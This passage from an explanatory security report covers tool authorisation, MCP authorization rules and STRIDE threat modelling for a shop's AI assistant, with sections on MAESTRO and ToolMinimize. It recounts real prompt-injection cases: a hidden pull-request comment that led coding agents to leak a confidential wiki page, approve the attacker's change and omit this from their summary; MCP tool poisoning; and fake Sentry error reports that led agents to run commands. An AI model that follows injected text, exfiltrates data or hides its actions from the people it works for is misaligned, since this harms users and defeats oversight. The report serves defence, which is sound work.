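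The check also improved retrieval. Forbidden items no longer took up places in the results, so the share of relevant, permitted items found rose by 0.298 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping each session's memory completely separate was just as safe, but the share found was 0.233 lower. A late check matched an early one on both safety and retrieval, but each test included only eight distracting items and the late check looked at 20 results, so permitted items were never crowded out.

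The shop could therefore limit each customer's chats to that customer's notes, which would keep the stranger's false claim out of other customers' chats. The claim would still appear in O'Brien's chats each time O'Brien returned, because O'Brien is allowed to read the note.

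## Whose authority does a tool call carry?

The permission checks on stored tickets and notes depend on which customer is signed in, but a refund call may not include that information. When the assistant refunds O'Brien's kettle, the payment company sees only the shop's secret key, which can refund any payment. The shop therefore has to decide whose authority the call carries before it uses the key.

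### Three ways to authorise a refund

The easiest option is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The orchestrator calls the refund tool as "support assistant", and that account may refund any order. The tool can't distinguish O'Brien's session from anyone else's unless a programmer adds code to pass along the customer number and check it.

Another option is a delegated token, a string that lets its holder act for customer 77 until it expires. The shop's sign-in service issues the token when O'Brien signs in. The orchestrator attaches it to every call and keeps it out of the context window. The refund tool reads the customer number from the token and rejects refunds for anyone else's orders. O'Brien has no account at the payment company, so the tool still uses the shop's key to make the payment, but only after that check.

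The narrowest option is a token that permits only one task, such as refunding order 1042 once, for at most £34, within the next ten minutes. It resembles the capabilities, or unforgeable tickets, that Hardy preferred for the Tymshare compiler.

Suppose the model reads a stranger's ticket during O'Brien's chat and follows an instruction in it:

| | Service account | O'Brien's delegated token | Token for one task |
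|---|---|---|---|
| What the instruction could do | Refund any customer's order | Refund O'Brien's other orders or change O'Brien's address | Trigger the refund on order 1042 |
| What the log would show | A refund by the assistant, with no customer named | A refund by O'Brien, who may not have asked for it | The customer, the order and the limit, plus any refused calls |
| What the arrangement costs | Very little to build, but one leaked credential exposes every order | A check in every tool, and tokens that may expire during a chat | Code to define each task, and more clicks for the customer |

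With the delegated token, the log would look as if O'Brien had clicked the refund button, which could cause trouble in a dispute. The shop should record that the assistant made the call on O'Brien's behalf. To find out why the assistant made the call, staff would also need a record of what the model had read.

A task token helps only if something other than the model decides what the task is. If the model can request a token for any order, an injected instruction can make it request one for the wrong order. Ordinary code could instead issue the token when O'Brien clicks on order 1042, and check the 30-day rule at the same time. This works well for a refund, but less well if O'Brien asks the assistant to sort out whatever went wrong with the last three deliveries, because nobody knows in advance which actions that request will need.

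### When the reader has more access than the writer

A delegated token prevents users from getting the assistant to exceed their own permissions. It doesn't stop a confused deputy when the instruction comes from someone else's text. If P(token) is the set of actions the token allows and P(author) is the set of actions the text's author could already take, then a successful injection gives the author access to

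```
P(token) − P(author)
```

that is, everything the token allows that the author could not do alone. For a stranger's ticket in O'Brien's chat, this means O'Brien's orders. But suppose a shop manager, who may refund any order, asks the assistant to summarise the day's tickets. The manager's token then gives the stranger access to every customer's orders, which is about as bad as the service account.

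Code review often creates the same imbalance. In Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service where teams store, test and release software, a developer proposes a change in a pull request and a colleague reviews it. Microsoft also supplies a tool server for the service. This program gives a coding agent tools to read pull requests, run release pipelines and open internal wiki pages, using the credentials of whoever is running the agent.

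On 21 July 2026 Manifold Security published an attack on this arrangement, which *Invisible Ink* (2026), a blog post from the security vendor Secure.com, describes in detail. Manifold's Francisco Rosales put instructions in the description of a pull request, inside a comment that the web page hides but the tool server returns in full. When a reviewer asked an agent to look at the change, the agent:

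1. read the hidden comment along with the visible description;
2. ran a pipeline in a project where the attacker had no rights;
3. opened a confidential wiki page;
4. posted the page's contents as a comment on the attacker's own pull request.

The hidden text also told the agent to approve the pull request and leave all of this out of its summary. Manifold confirmed the attack with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Underhill (2026) also emphasises in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent was using the developer's permissions. Every permission check passed, and the calls would appear in a log under the reviewer's name.

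Microsoft's tool server already marked untrusted text in pipeline output and wiki pages as data, but it did not do this for pull request descriptions. Microsoft's security team acknowledged and triaged Manifold's report, but had not released a fix when Secure.com published its post on 22 July. The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often, and *Invisible Ink* mentions no real victims.

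About two weeks later, Microsoft made a hosted version of the tool server generally available. In InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Microsoft engineer Farhan Shahnewaz praises it because the assistant inherits exactly the developer's permissions. This improves on a shared key in a configuration file, but it wouldn't stop Manifold's attack, which needed only the developer's permissions.

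Secure.com recommends limiting the agent's token to the project under review, which would have blocked the pipeline in the other project. It would not have stopped the agent from approving the attacker's change, since approval is a normal part of a review. To prevent that, the team would have to remove the agent's approval tool and leave approval to the human reviewer.

### How a model finds its tools

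The Azure DevOps tool server uses MCP, the shared standard for connecting models to tools. Suppose the shop's courier runs an MCP server too, and the shop connects its assistant to it. The orchestrator asks the server which tools it has and receives a list with entries like this:

```
name:         track_parcel
description:  Returns the latest location of a parcel.
arguments:    parcel_number (text)
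```

The orchestrator copies the list into the context window, so the courier's text is now part of every chat, including those unrelated to parcels.

**Misleading descriptions.** A hostile tool server can put instructions to the model in a tool's description, a technique called tool poisoning. Microsoft (2025) warned that users normally don't see these descriptions. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) gives the example of a description that tells a coding agent to read the developer's private login key and send it to a logging tool, supposedly to verify the connection. The attacker's own tool doesn't have to run. The courier has no credentials for the shop's refund tool, but a sentence in the description of `track_parcel` could lead the model to call the refund tool.

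Because the courier hosts the server, it can change a tool's description after the shop has approved it, without the shop installing anything. Microsoft says some researchers call this a "rug pull". The orchestrator could keep a copy of the approved descriptions and refuse to use a tool whose description has changed, but someone would then have to review even harmless edits.

The shop has a tool called `send_email`, and the courier might offer one with the same name. If the orchestrator or the model confuses them, a receipt with O'Brien's address could go to the courier's server. Adding the server's name to each tool's name prevents accidental clashes, but it is less effective against a hostile server that advertises its tool as newer or more reliable. The November 2025 changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025) lists guidance on tool names among its major changes, but the operator of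 a hostile server has no reason to follow it.

Accurate labels on a server's tools can help a model avoid mistakes. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that it was adding labels to the Azure DevOps server to show which tools only read data, which destroy it and which reach external systems. However, the labels come from the server itself, so an orchestrator that skips human approval for tools labelled "read-only" is relying on the server operator's honesty.

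MCP has also let a tool server ask the client's model to write text for it, and request context from all the other connected servers. The July 2026 changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates both features. This should eventually remove one way for the courier to read text from the shop's other tools.

A malicious tool server can also attack the software that connects to it. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a flaw that let such a server run code on a developer's Windows computer when the developer started to sign in, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). OpenCode has since patched the flaw. Restricting which tools the model could call would not have prevented the attack, because starting to sign in was enough to trigger it.

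Listing these problems is much easier than determining how common they are. In March 2026, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* noted that little testing had yet compared how real MCP clients handle poisoned descriptions. Stein's study of public agent tools shows what the tools can do but doesn't measure how many have hostile descriptions.

### The MCP authorization rules

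MCP's rules for tokens are based on OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "sign in with Google", and involve three parties. The client is the software that connects to the tool server, which in the shop is the orchestrator. An authorization server identifies the user and issues the token. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the tool server checks that the token is meant for it and covers the requested action, then applies any local rules.

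Suppose the assistant needs the courier's server for the first time:

1. The orchestrator sends a request without a token. The courier's server refuses it and lists the permissions needed, called scopes.
2. The orchestrator finds the courier's authorization server and opens its sign-in page, where a shop employee approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token for the courier's tool server.
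4. The orchestrator attaches the token to every later request, and the tool server checks it each time.

The current rules date from 28 July 2026. They appear in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and a companion document, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). The main ones are:

| Rule | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The client must name the server a token is for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other | An attacker who steals a token from one server could use it at another |
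| A tool server must not pass on a token it received from a client | A system behind the tool server would have to accept a token meant for someone else |
| The client should request only the scopes it needs | One stolen token could open everything the user can reach |
| If a sign-in response names the authorization server it came from, the client must check the name | A hostile authorization server could collect codes issued by an honest one |
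| A tool server that uses one fixed identity at another company must get the user's consent for each newly registered client | An attacker's client could benefit from consent that the user gave to a different one |

The ban on passing tokens through matters in a chain of services. If the courier's server needs data from a warehouse company, it must get a separate token from the warehouse's authorization server. Otherwise, the warehouse would have to accept tokens issued for the courier, and anyone who got hold of one could use it there. It would also be hard to tell the shop's requests from the courier's in the warehouse's log.

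The last rule in the table addresses the confused deputy problem. If a tool server always presents the same identity to another company, that company's system may store O'Brien's approval of the server and not ask again. An attacker could then connect a different client through the same tool server and use O'Brien's earlier approval.

These protections have large gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server running on a developer's own computer is supposed to take its credentials from the local environment, so it may have whatever access the developer's stored keys allow. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, writes that naming the intended server and checking it are "still widely omitted", although neither requirement is new.

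The rules also let a token's permissions grow during a session. If the assistant has permission to read orders and then attempts a refund, the server can refuse and list the missing scope. The orchestrator should then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one:

```
before:  orders:read
after:   orders:read + refunds:write
```

The specification combines permissions so that the client doesn't lose any it still needs. But the orchestrator may still hold a token that can issue refunds when the model reads a stranger's ticket an hour later. An injected instruction could also trigger the request for more permissions, and a user in the middle of a real task might well approve it.

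Even a perfect implementation of these rules would not have stopped the Azure DevOps attack, because the agent presented a valid token to the right server and requested actions the reviewer was allowed to take. The rules establish who may make a call, but they include no check on whose text led the model to make it.

### Identity standards for agents

Much of this system depends on specifications that are still drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They include OAuth 2.1, which MCP builds on, and the method MCP now recommends for identifying client software.

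Under that method, a client's identifier is a web address where the authorization server reads a description of the client. MCP has deprecated its older method, in which clients register themselves automatically. The newer method makes it harder to impersonate a client that runs on a company's website, but it protects software on a user's own computer less well, because another program there may be able to claim the same local address. The specification therefore says authorization servers should show an extra warning for these local clients.

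Large identity providers haven't caught up. Microsoft's hosted Azure DevOps server relies on Entra, the company's sign-in system. When the server launched, Entra supported neither the old registration method nor the new one, so Claude Code, ChatGPT and Cursor could not connect, although Microsoft's own clients could. Teams using those agents had to keep running the tool server themselves and managing its credentials. InfoQ concludes that MCP can standardise how a client finds and calls tools, but leaves identity to each vendor.

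Companies also want to approve tool servers centrally, so that employees don't have to sign in to each one. According to *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026), MCP introduced an option for this on 18 June 2026, which lets an employer's identity system grant access to all the approved servers. This also makes it easier to revoke access when someone leaves. But employees' agents may then routinely hold permissions for many services at once, so an injected instruction could reach more of them.

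In all of these arrangements, the token identifies a client and usually a user, such as Claude Code and a senior developer. If the developer asks for a code review in one window and a production release in another, the same identity can cover both. To separate them, their company would need to issue a narrower token for each task.

### Fake error reports as a way in

An attacker may not need an account. In June 2026, Tenet Security reported an attack that begins with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how it works.

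A website that uses Sentry contains a public credential that lets visitors' browsers send error reports but not read them. Sentry documents this credential as safe to publish. An attacker copies it and sends a false error report, formatted to look like Sentry's advice on fixing a problem. Later a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, treats the attacker's text as Sentry's advice and runs the command in it with the developer's full privileges.

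| Boundary | What the check establishes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet to Sentry | The report has a valid public credential | A look at the website's code |
| Sentry to the agent | The developer may read the error reports | Nothing more |
| Agent to the developer's computer | The developer may run the command | A model that follows the text |

A write-only credential was reasonable when only people read the error reports. A false report could waste a developer's time, but the developer would probably hesitate before running a strange command from it. Similarly, staff used to read every ticket from the shop's support form, and now a model with a refund tool reads them too.

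Tenet says it confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found at least 2,388 organisations with credentials that would let an attacker send them false reports, but the attack works only if someone at the organisation has also connected an agent to Sentry.

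Tenet's 85% is far above the 0.3% that Gray Swan's fixed list of coding attacks achieved against Claude Fable 5.1, even with 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 is newer than the agents Tenet tested, which probably explains part of the difference. Tenet's task also made the attack harder to resist. The developer had asked the agent to act on the error reports, so an instruction to repair something looked natural in a way that an instruction to send an email would not. Tenet sells security for AI agents and benefits from alarming results, but the weakness it describes is plausible whatever the exact percentage.

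This looks more like ordinary indirect prompt injection through a trusted tool than the "new class of attack" that Tenet claims it is, according to Muncaster. Better tokens would not have stopped the false report from reaching the developer's agent, since Sentry's MCP server was correct to give it the developer's own error reports. A narrower Sentry token would not have limited the damage either, because the agent ran the command on the developer's computer, where it should have had fewer privileges.

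### What the arguments give away

A tool call can harm the user even when no attacker is involved and the call is properly authorised. Its arguments often go to another company, and they may contain more data than that company needs. In Li and Xu's tests, most calls included unnecessary private data. This finding was part of the case for ToolMinimize, a program that rewrites each call before it is sent.

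Li and Xu treat the boundary between the agent and a tool as semi-trusted, because the tool's operator does the job but may also keep, analyse or sell the data. They also draw a boundary between agents, where trust varies because the user agreed only to the first agent's practices, while the second may receive the whole conversation and call further tools.

ToolMinimize gives each call a privacy cost, which adds up the private items in its arguments:

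```
cost = sum over items of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)
```

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure is 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote tool from the same provider, 0.8 for a tool from an outside company with a data contract, and 1.0 if that company has no contract. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the field that contains the item and 1 if it doesn't, so only unnecessary data adds to the total.

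Suppose the assistant asks the courier to track a parcel. In an optional notes field it adds O'Brien's phone number and mentions that the kettle burned O'Brien's hand. Both items have a sensitivity of 4, and the courier has a data contract, so the cost is

```
4 × 0.8 × 1  +  4 × 0.8 × 1  =  6.4
```

ToolMinimize would delete the notes field, reducing the cost to zero. In other cases, it makes a value less precise, for example by reducing a street address to a city, or replaces it with a harmless made-up one. Blocking the call would also protect O'Brien's data, but then nobody would find the parcel. In one of Li and Xu's comparisons, a tool that blocked calls containing highly sensitive data let only 3% of tasks go ahead.

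ToolMinimize reduced privacy exposure by 81% to 92%, depending on the model, on 307 calls written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The reduction was 79% on tool definitions from 25 public MCP servers, including those for Shopify and GitHub. The median delay was 1.77 milliseconds.

These percentages overstate the protection because the score includes only items that ToolMinimize detects. Anything it misses goes to the outside company unchanged. Its basic version found fewer than half of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Adding a language-analysis tool raised this to 74% but took another 26 milliseconds.

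Li and Xu also report that every rewritten call in the live test was valid, but "valid" means only that the call had the right format and kept its required fields. When they ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests that had lost the address the user wanted to find. The shop would face the same problem if ToolMinimize removed O'Brien's street from a request to collect the broken kettle.

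Email is harder still, because the message body is a required field and can contain anything. The basic version of ToolMinimize treated everything in the body as necessary and removed nothing. An optional second step uses GPT-4o to check whether each private item is essential to the task. With this step, ToolMinimize removed all the unnecessary items it had detected in the test emails and messages, but the step takes about 0.8 seconds per call and relies on another model's judgement.

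Li and Xu leave prompt injection out of scope. If a stranger's ticket leads the assistant to email O'Brien's address to the stranger, the second step might remove the address because O'Brien's task doesn't need it, or keep it if the injected instruction has also changed what the task appears to be.

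## Does STRIDE still work on the new diagram?

Researchers found most of the attacks described so far by trying them on finished products. Threat modelling is meant to find such problems earlier, from a diagram of the system, and analysts have used the STRIDE checklist for this since 1999. STRIDE still works well on the ordinary code around the shop's model, but it is weaker on the model itself, because each category suggests a type of fix and most of those fixes don't stop prompt injection.

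### A checklist from 1999

STRIDE comes from *The threats to our products*, by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), an internal Microsoft article that recommended checking every product design for six kinds of threat. People outside the company could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

The article covers products such as Windows NT and Office, but parts of it fit the shop's assistant. Under elevation of privilege, Kohnfelder and Garg describe a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user, which is a confused deputy. They also warn about administrators who browse untrusted websites or edit untrusted documents while holding full privileges. An agent that reads a stranger's ticket while holding a shop manager's token creates a similar risk. But Kohnfelder and Garg left the administrator problem out of the six categories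 because they thought software could not fully solve it and customers would also need policies.

Microsoft used to ask its teams to brainstorm threats, which Shostack (2007), in *STRIDE chart*, wrote worked a lot better with some structure. Microsoft settled on STRIDE per element, in which the analyst goes through the data-flow diagram one element at a time and considers only the threats that tend to affect that type of element. These are spoofing and repudiation for an external entity; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service for a data flow; those three plus repudiation for a data store; and all six STRIDE threats for a process. The scheme focuses on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, so *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) does not claim that it applies everywhere.

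In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst instead examines each data flow together with the elements at both ends. An analyst who looks at the shop's ticket archive alone asks whether someone could alter a stored ticket without permission, and the answer may be no. Examining how tickets pass between the archive and the model makes the analyst more likely to notice that a ticket's author could be the attacker. Neither variant traces the ticket's influence onwards to the refund tool.

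*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) found no significant difference in precision or productivity between the variants. However, the 45 students in the study analysed a home monitoring system that had no language model.

### STRIDE applied to the chat assistant

Each category corresponds to a security property that the threat violates:

| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the shop's assistant | Where it happens |
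|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: people and programs are who they claim to be | A stranger words a ticket as a note from the shop's staff, and the model treats it as one | Ticket archive to model |
| Tampering | Integrity: nobody improperly changes data or code | A delivery note leads the model to put the wrong amount in a refund call | Order record to model, then model to refund tool |
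| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can plausibly deny what they did | O'Brien denies asking for a refund, and the log names only the assistant | Model to refund tool |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only authorised people see the data | The ticket search returns a neighbour's complaint, and the model repeats it to O'Brien | Ticket archive to model, then model to customer |
| Denial of service | Availability: the service works when people need it | One customer's message leads to hundreds of ticket searches, and other customers get no answer | Model to ticket search |
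| Elevation of privilege | Authorization: people can do only what they have permission to do | A customer gets the assistant to refund someone else's order with the shop's key | Model to refund tool |

Ordinary code can handle five of these examples. It can compare the refund with the price paid, log the customer's number with every call, filter the ticket search, limit the number of calls per chat, and check who owns the order. An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection could have suggested all five measures from the diagram.

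The spoofing example is harder to fix. The stranger signed in under their own name, so a better password system wouldn't help. The orchestrator could attach the author's name to the ticket, but the model would still have to give that name more weight than the ticket's wording.

### The AI Village model of June 2023

In June 2023, a security consultant using the name GTKlondike wrote an early worked example, *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, with input from AI Village, a community of AI security specialists.

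The diagram has only four elements: outside sources of text, the model, functions on the server, and private data. There is a trust boundary between the model and each of the others. GTKlondike went through STRIDE at each boundary and found seven vulnerabilities, one of which appears at two boundaries:

| Boundary | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Outside text and model | Users can override the developer's instructions; users can change settings such as which model answers; users may give private information to another company; the model cannot reliably keep its input secret |
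| Model and server functions | Whoever influences the model's input can control its output; results from functions go back to the model without a filter |
| Model and private data | The same control over the output; the model does not enforce permissions |

GTKlondike's main rule is to treat all model output as untrusted, because outside text may have shaped it. Data can therefore do harm in both directions across the boundary with the user, since a user's message can manipulate the model and the model's answer can contain a script that attacks the user's browser. GTKlondike also recommends treating the model's access to private data like a typical user's. In the shop, the order lookup should therefore check ownership just as it would if O'Brien had called it directly.

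This advice still holds, but one of GTKlondike's assumptions would cause trouble at the shop. GTKlondike assumes that text from server functions comes only from internal channels, and counts web pages and emails as outside sources. The delivery note fits neither group, because it comes from the shop's own database but a customer wrote it. GTKlondike recommends filtering what functions return, but mostly to remove sensitive information rather than hostile instructions.

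### Eight zones in a healthcare assistant

In 2025, Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, applied STRIDE per element to a much more detailed design. Their assistant answers questions from patients and doctors using medical records. The diagram contains 5 external entities, 33 data flows, 7 processes and 4 data stores. Under the per-element rules, the number of combinations of element and threat to consider is

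```
5×2 + 33×3 + 7×6 + 4×4 = 167
```

Nagaraja and Bahsi had room to publish their analysis of only one element of each type.

Nagaraja and Bahsi had to choose an element type for the language model, and they drew it as a process, partly because a data store would have left out spoofing and elevation of privilege. If they had used another company's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. The shop probably rents its model this way, which could be a problem. The model would be just as vulnerable to prompt injection on someone else's servers, but Nagaraja and Bahsi list that threat under tampering, which an analyst following the per-element rules would not consider for an external entity. The analyst could still find prompt injection on a data flow, as Nagaraja and Bahsi did on the flow from the user to the web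 application.

The diagram also has eight trust zones, which cover the user, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, the model, the outside supplier of model updates, model management, and logging. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat components inside a zone as trusted, generally don't analyze them directly, and focus on the flows between zones. They make an exception for one data store in the orchestrator's zone, where they consider planted data. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), they extended the work and again assumed that flows inside a zone were secure.

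The model has a zone to itself, but its decisions also travel inside the orchestrator's zone. A planner there turns the model's output into instructions, and an executor carries them out, for example by fetching patient records. Suppose an outside medical reference page contains an instruction to look up a different patient:

1. The executor fetches the page, which crosses into the orchestrator's zone.
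2. The planner gives the text to the model, and the model adds the lookup to its plan.
3. The planner passes the plan to the executor. This flow stays inside the zone, so the method assumes it is secure.
4. The executor asks the healthcare platform for the record.

The attacker's text becomes an action at step 3. An analyst might still catch the problem at one of the other steps, where data crosses a boundary, but by step 4 the action looks like a normal request from the component that is supposed to request records.

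The assumption is more harmful when the model shares a zone with other components. An analyst at the shop might draw one zone around the orchestrator, the model and the ticket archive because they all belong to the same application. The analyst would then treat the flow from the archive to the model as secure and miss the stranger's ticket.

A trusted zone makes sense when a component's behaviour depends on code that the shop can inspect. A model's behaviour also depends on what it has just read, so it may be safe to trust at the start of a chat but not after a single ticket search. Shostack pointed out a related problem in 2008, that data which passes a check is trustworthy only for certain purposes. A delivery note that passes a length check is fit to print on a parcel label, but it may still be unsafe to give to a model with a refund tool.

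The 2026 study adds attack trees, because a list of threats for each component doesn't show how an attacker would combine them. An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and works down to the conditions needed to reach it. One for the shop might look like this:

```
Goal: a stranger learns O'Brien's address
  AND  the search retrieves the stranger's ticket in O'Brien's chat
  AND  the address is in the context window
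  AND  the model follows the ticket
  AND  the address can leave the shop, because
           the email tool accepts any recipient
       OR  the chat page loads images from outside websites
```

The shop can stop this attack by preventing any one of the four conditions, but preventing the last one means closing both exits. Nagaraja and Bahsi score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. They base the likelihood on the most feasible path. The tree would also have helped with the medical reference page, but only if someone had thought of that path.

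### Two kinds of tampering

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* uses STRIDE to decide what to look for in the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The paper draws boundaries where user input enters the agent, where the agent passes work to its tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary, the paper examines what attacker-controlled data crosses, what privileged operation follows, and which code connects the two.

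They therefore split tampering into two categories. In the first, attacker data enters the prompt, for example when the agent's instructions include a folder name that someone chose to mislead the model. In the second, attacker data reaches the tool dispatcher, the code that turns the model's output into a file operation or shell command. A fix in one place doesn't protect the other. Even if the shop removes strange characters from delivery notes before the model reads them, the refund tool can still receive a bad order number.

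One set of code-scanning rules, 47 for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL, covers five categories of threat, including spoofing, information disclosure and elevation of privilege from STRIDE. The set omits denial of service because it mostly shows up only when the software runs, so reading the code would not reveal it. It also omits repudiation because the integrity of audit logs was treated as a separate subject.

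The rules were based on 229 published OpenClaw flaws and tested on 217 that became public later. The new rules raised the share of flaws that Semgrep found from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's share from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw counted as finding it. On OpenClaw's current code, the scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings with the new rules. A reviewer checked 25 from each and judged 3 in each sample to be correct, or 12%.

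Many of the 446 flaws were familiar types. Authorization bypass was the largest group, with 77, followed by path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the intended folder) and command injection. Only three Semgrep rules and four CodeQL rules concern prompts, compared with 14 and 12, respectively, for permissions and isolation. The audit is therefore good evidence that STRIDE can guide a search for flaws in the code around a model, but much weaker evidence about the model itself, because the rules never test whether a model follows an injected instruction.

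The rules also did badly when a flaw depended on what the developers had intended. A scanner can't distinguish an incomplete list of blocked items from a complete one, and even CodeQL with the new rules found only half of those flaws.

### One ticket in three categories

Microsoft now doubts that its older methods are enough, writing that AI creates attack surfaces that "do not map cleanly to classic threat models". According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), its AI Red Team, which tests the company's products by attacking them, published a separate list of agent failures in April 2025 because the threats did not fit existing frameworks.

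Shostack (2026) is less pessimistic in *PHANTOM-B*. He thinks STRIDE still applies to the whole system and that data-flow diagrams can include models and tool servers without new symbols. But he thinks STRIDE may miss threats unique to language models, and has written an additional checklist for that part of the system.

Overlap between STRIDE categories isn't necessarily a problem. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (University of Wisconsin-Madison, 2025), a chapter from a textbook co-written by the person who assembled the acronym, explains that some threats belong to more than one category and that fixing one often deals with the others. For example, someone who impersonates an administrator both commits spoofing and gains privileges, and a better sign-in system prevents both.

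A stranger's ticket that tells the model to email O'Brien's address is also spoofing, tampering and elevation of privilege at once, but the usual fixes don't work as well:

- **Spoofing** suggests stronger authentication, but the stranger used their own account.
- **Tampering** suggests protecting tickets from unauthorised changes, but nobody changed this one after the stranger wrote it.
- **Elevation of privilege** suggests checking O'Brien's permissions before each call. This keeps the attacker away from other customers' orders, but O'Brien has permission to see the address.

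An analyst who lists the attack only under tampering could therefore fully protect the archive and still leave the assistant exposed. The healthcare study avoids this mistake by recommending input filters and changes to the model's training. Those measures come from knowledge of prompt injection, which the STRIDE category alone does not provide.

### Chance, permitted steps and honest mistakes

In a typical STRIDE review, the team decides whether it has fixed each threat. This works for an ownership check, which the refund tool either has or lacks, but not for a model that follows an injected instruction once in 200 attempts. Microsoft concludes that developers have to think about ranges of behaviour. A tester who sees the model ignore one hostile ticket has learned very little, so the shop would need to record how often such attacks succeed instead of marking the threat as fixed.

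STRIDE also gives analysts little help with harm that comes from a sequence of permitted steps. Kohnfelder and Garg knew attacks could have several steps, but described them as a series of break-ins, each leading to the next. In the attack on O'Brien's address, the assistant is allowed to read the order, search the tickets and send an email, so no step is a break-in. The harm comes from letting a stranger's text determine the recipient. The reviewer in the Azure DevOps attack likewise had permission for everything the agent did. An analyst who examines one element or one interaction at a time could find nothing wrong with any step in either attack.

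Finally, a model can cause harm without an attacker. The 1999 article allows for this, since it defines a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that harms the system. If O'Brien asks an innocent question and the model reveals a neighbour's complaint, that is still information disclosure. If the model misplaces a digit and refunds £340 for the £34 kettle, an analyst could call it tampering, because Kohnfelder and Garg include data that faulty code corrupts, but an analyst looking for attackers would probably not think of this error.

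Some harms fit none of STRIDE's categories. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter gives the example of a medical device whose settings injure a patient, and suggests adding another D to the acronym for "damage" or "danger". Analysts have also excluded the model's accidental errors. GTKlondike regards invented answers as a known limitation to plan around rather than a vulnerability. The 2025 healthcare study excludes over-reliance on the model and assumes that its output is trustworthy. Leaving wrong answers out of a threat model is reasonable if another team handles them. For a healthcare assistant, though, accidental bad advice could easily hurt more patients than an attack.

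### Drawing the diagram in more detail

A defender of STRIDE could reply that many of these problems come from a crude drawing. The original chat diagram has a single arrow from past tickets to the model and doesn't show who wrote the text. It also treats the order record as one item, although the shop's code wrote the price and a customer wrote the delivery note. A better version separates text by author and splits the orchestrator into the part that builds the prompt and the part that runs the tools:

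```
customer's message      ──╫──┐
stranger's ticket       ──╫──┤
delivery note           ──╫──┼──> prompt builder ──╫──> model
staff reply to a ticket ─────┤                            │
price and order date    ─────┘                            ╫

v
           refund tool, email tool, searches <──╫── tool dispatcher
```

This drawing fixes several earlier mistakes. The stranger's ticket now crosses a trust boundary even though it comes from the shop's own archive. The drawing also shows the two places where tampering needs different fixes, and it no longer hides the step from the model's plan to the action inside a trusted zone. If the shop labels each tool with the credentials it uses, the drawing will also show which calls carry the shop's key.

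The extra detail takes work because each new data flow adds three threats to consider. Shostack reported that a typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, so the shop's diagram would still be small. A company with hundreds of tools would have a harder time, and would have to update its diagram whenever someone connected another tool.

Even in a very detailed diagram, all the text passes through one model. The diagram shows that the stranger's ticket can affect the refund tool, but not how often it will or what other calls the model will make along the way. A correct refund and a refund of ten times the price also look the same on the diagram.

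The shop might get the most from this diagram by looking for arrows to remove. If its code never puts strangers' tickets into a chat where the model can use the refund tool, nobody has to estimate how often the model would follow instructions in them.

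## What do the newer threat-modelling methods add?

Since early 2025, several groups have published threat-modelling methods for applications in which a model chooses which calls to make. Some provide a procedure, some a list of threats to check the design against, and some a record of past attacks. For the shop's refund tool, the lists mostly rename problems that a detailed diagram already shows. The more useful additions help an analyst trace an attack through several components or deal with harm that nobody intended.

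### MAESTRO

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Huang reviewed STRIDE and five other established methods and concluded that all of them needed additions to handle agents. STRIDE, for example, doesn't explicitly cover interactions between agents.

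MAESTRO divides an agent into seven layers and lists threats for each:

| Layer | One of the listed threats | Where it could arise in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | The model the shop rents |
| 2. Data operations | Someone plants data in the retrieval system | The ticket archive and its index |
| 3. Agent frameworks | A software library contains malicious code | The orchestrator |
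| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker moves from one server to another | The shop's servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs expose private data | The record of chats and tool calls |
| 6. Security and compliance | An attack evades an AI security tool | The detector for injected instructions |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Someone manipulates an agent into misusing its tools | The refund tool |

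The procedure has six steps:

1. Break the system down into the seven layers.
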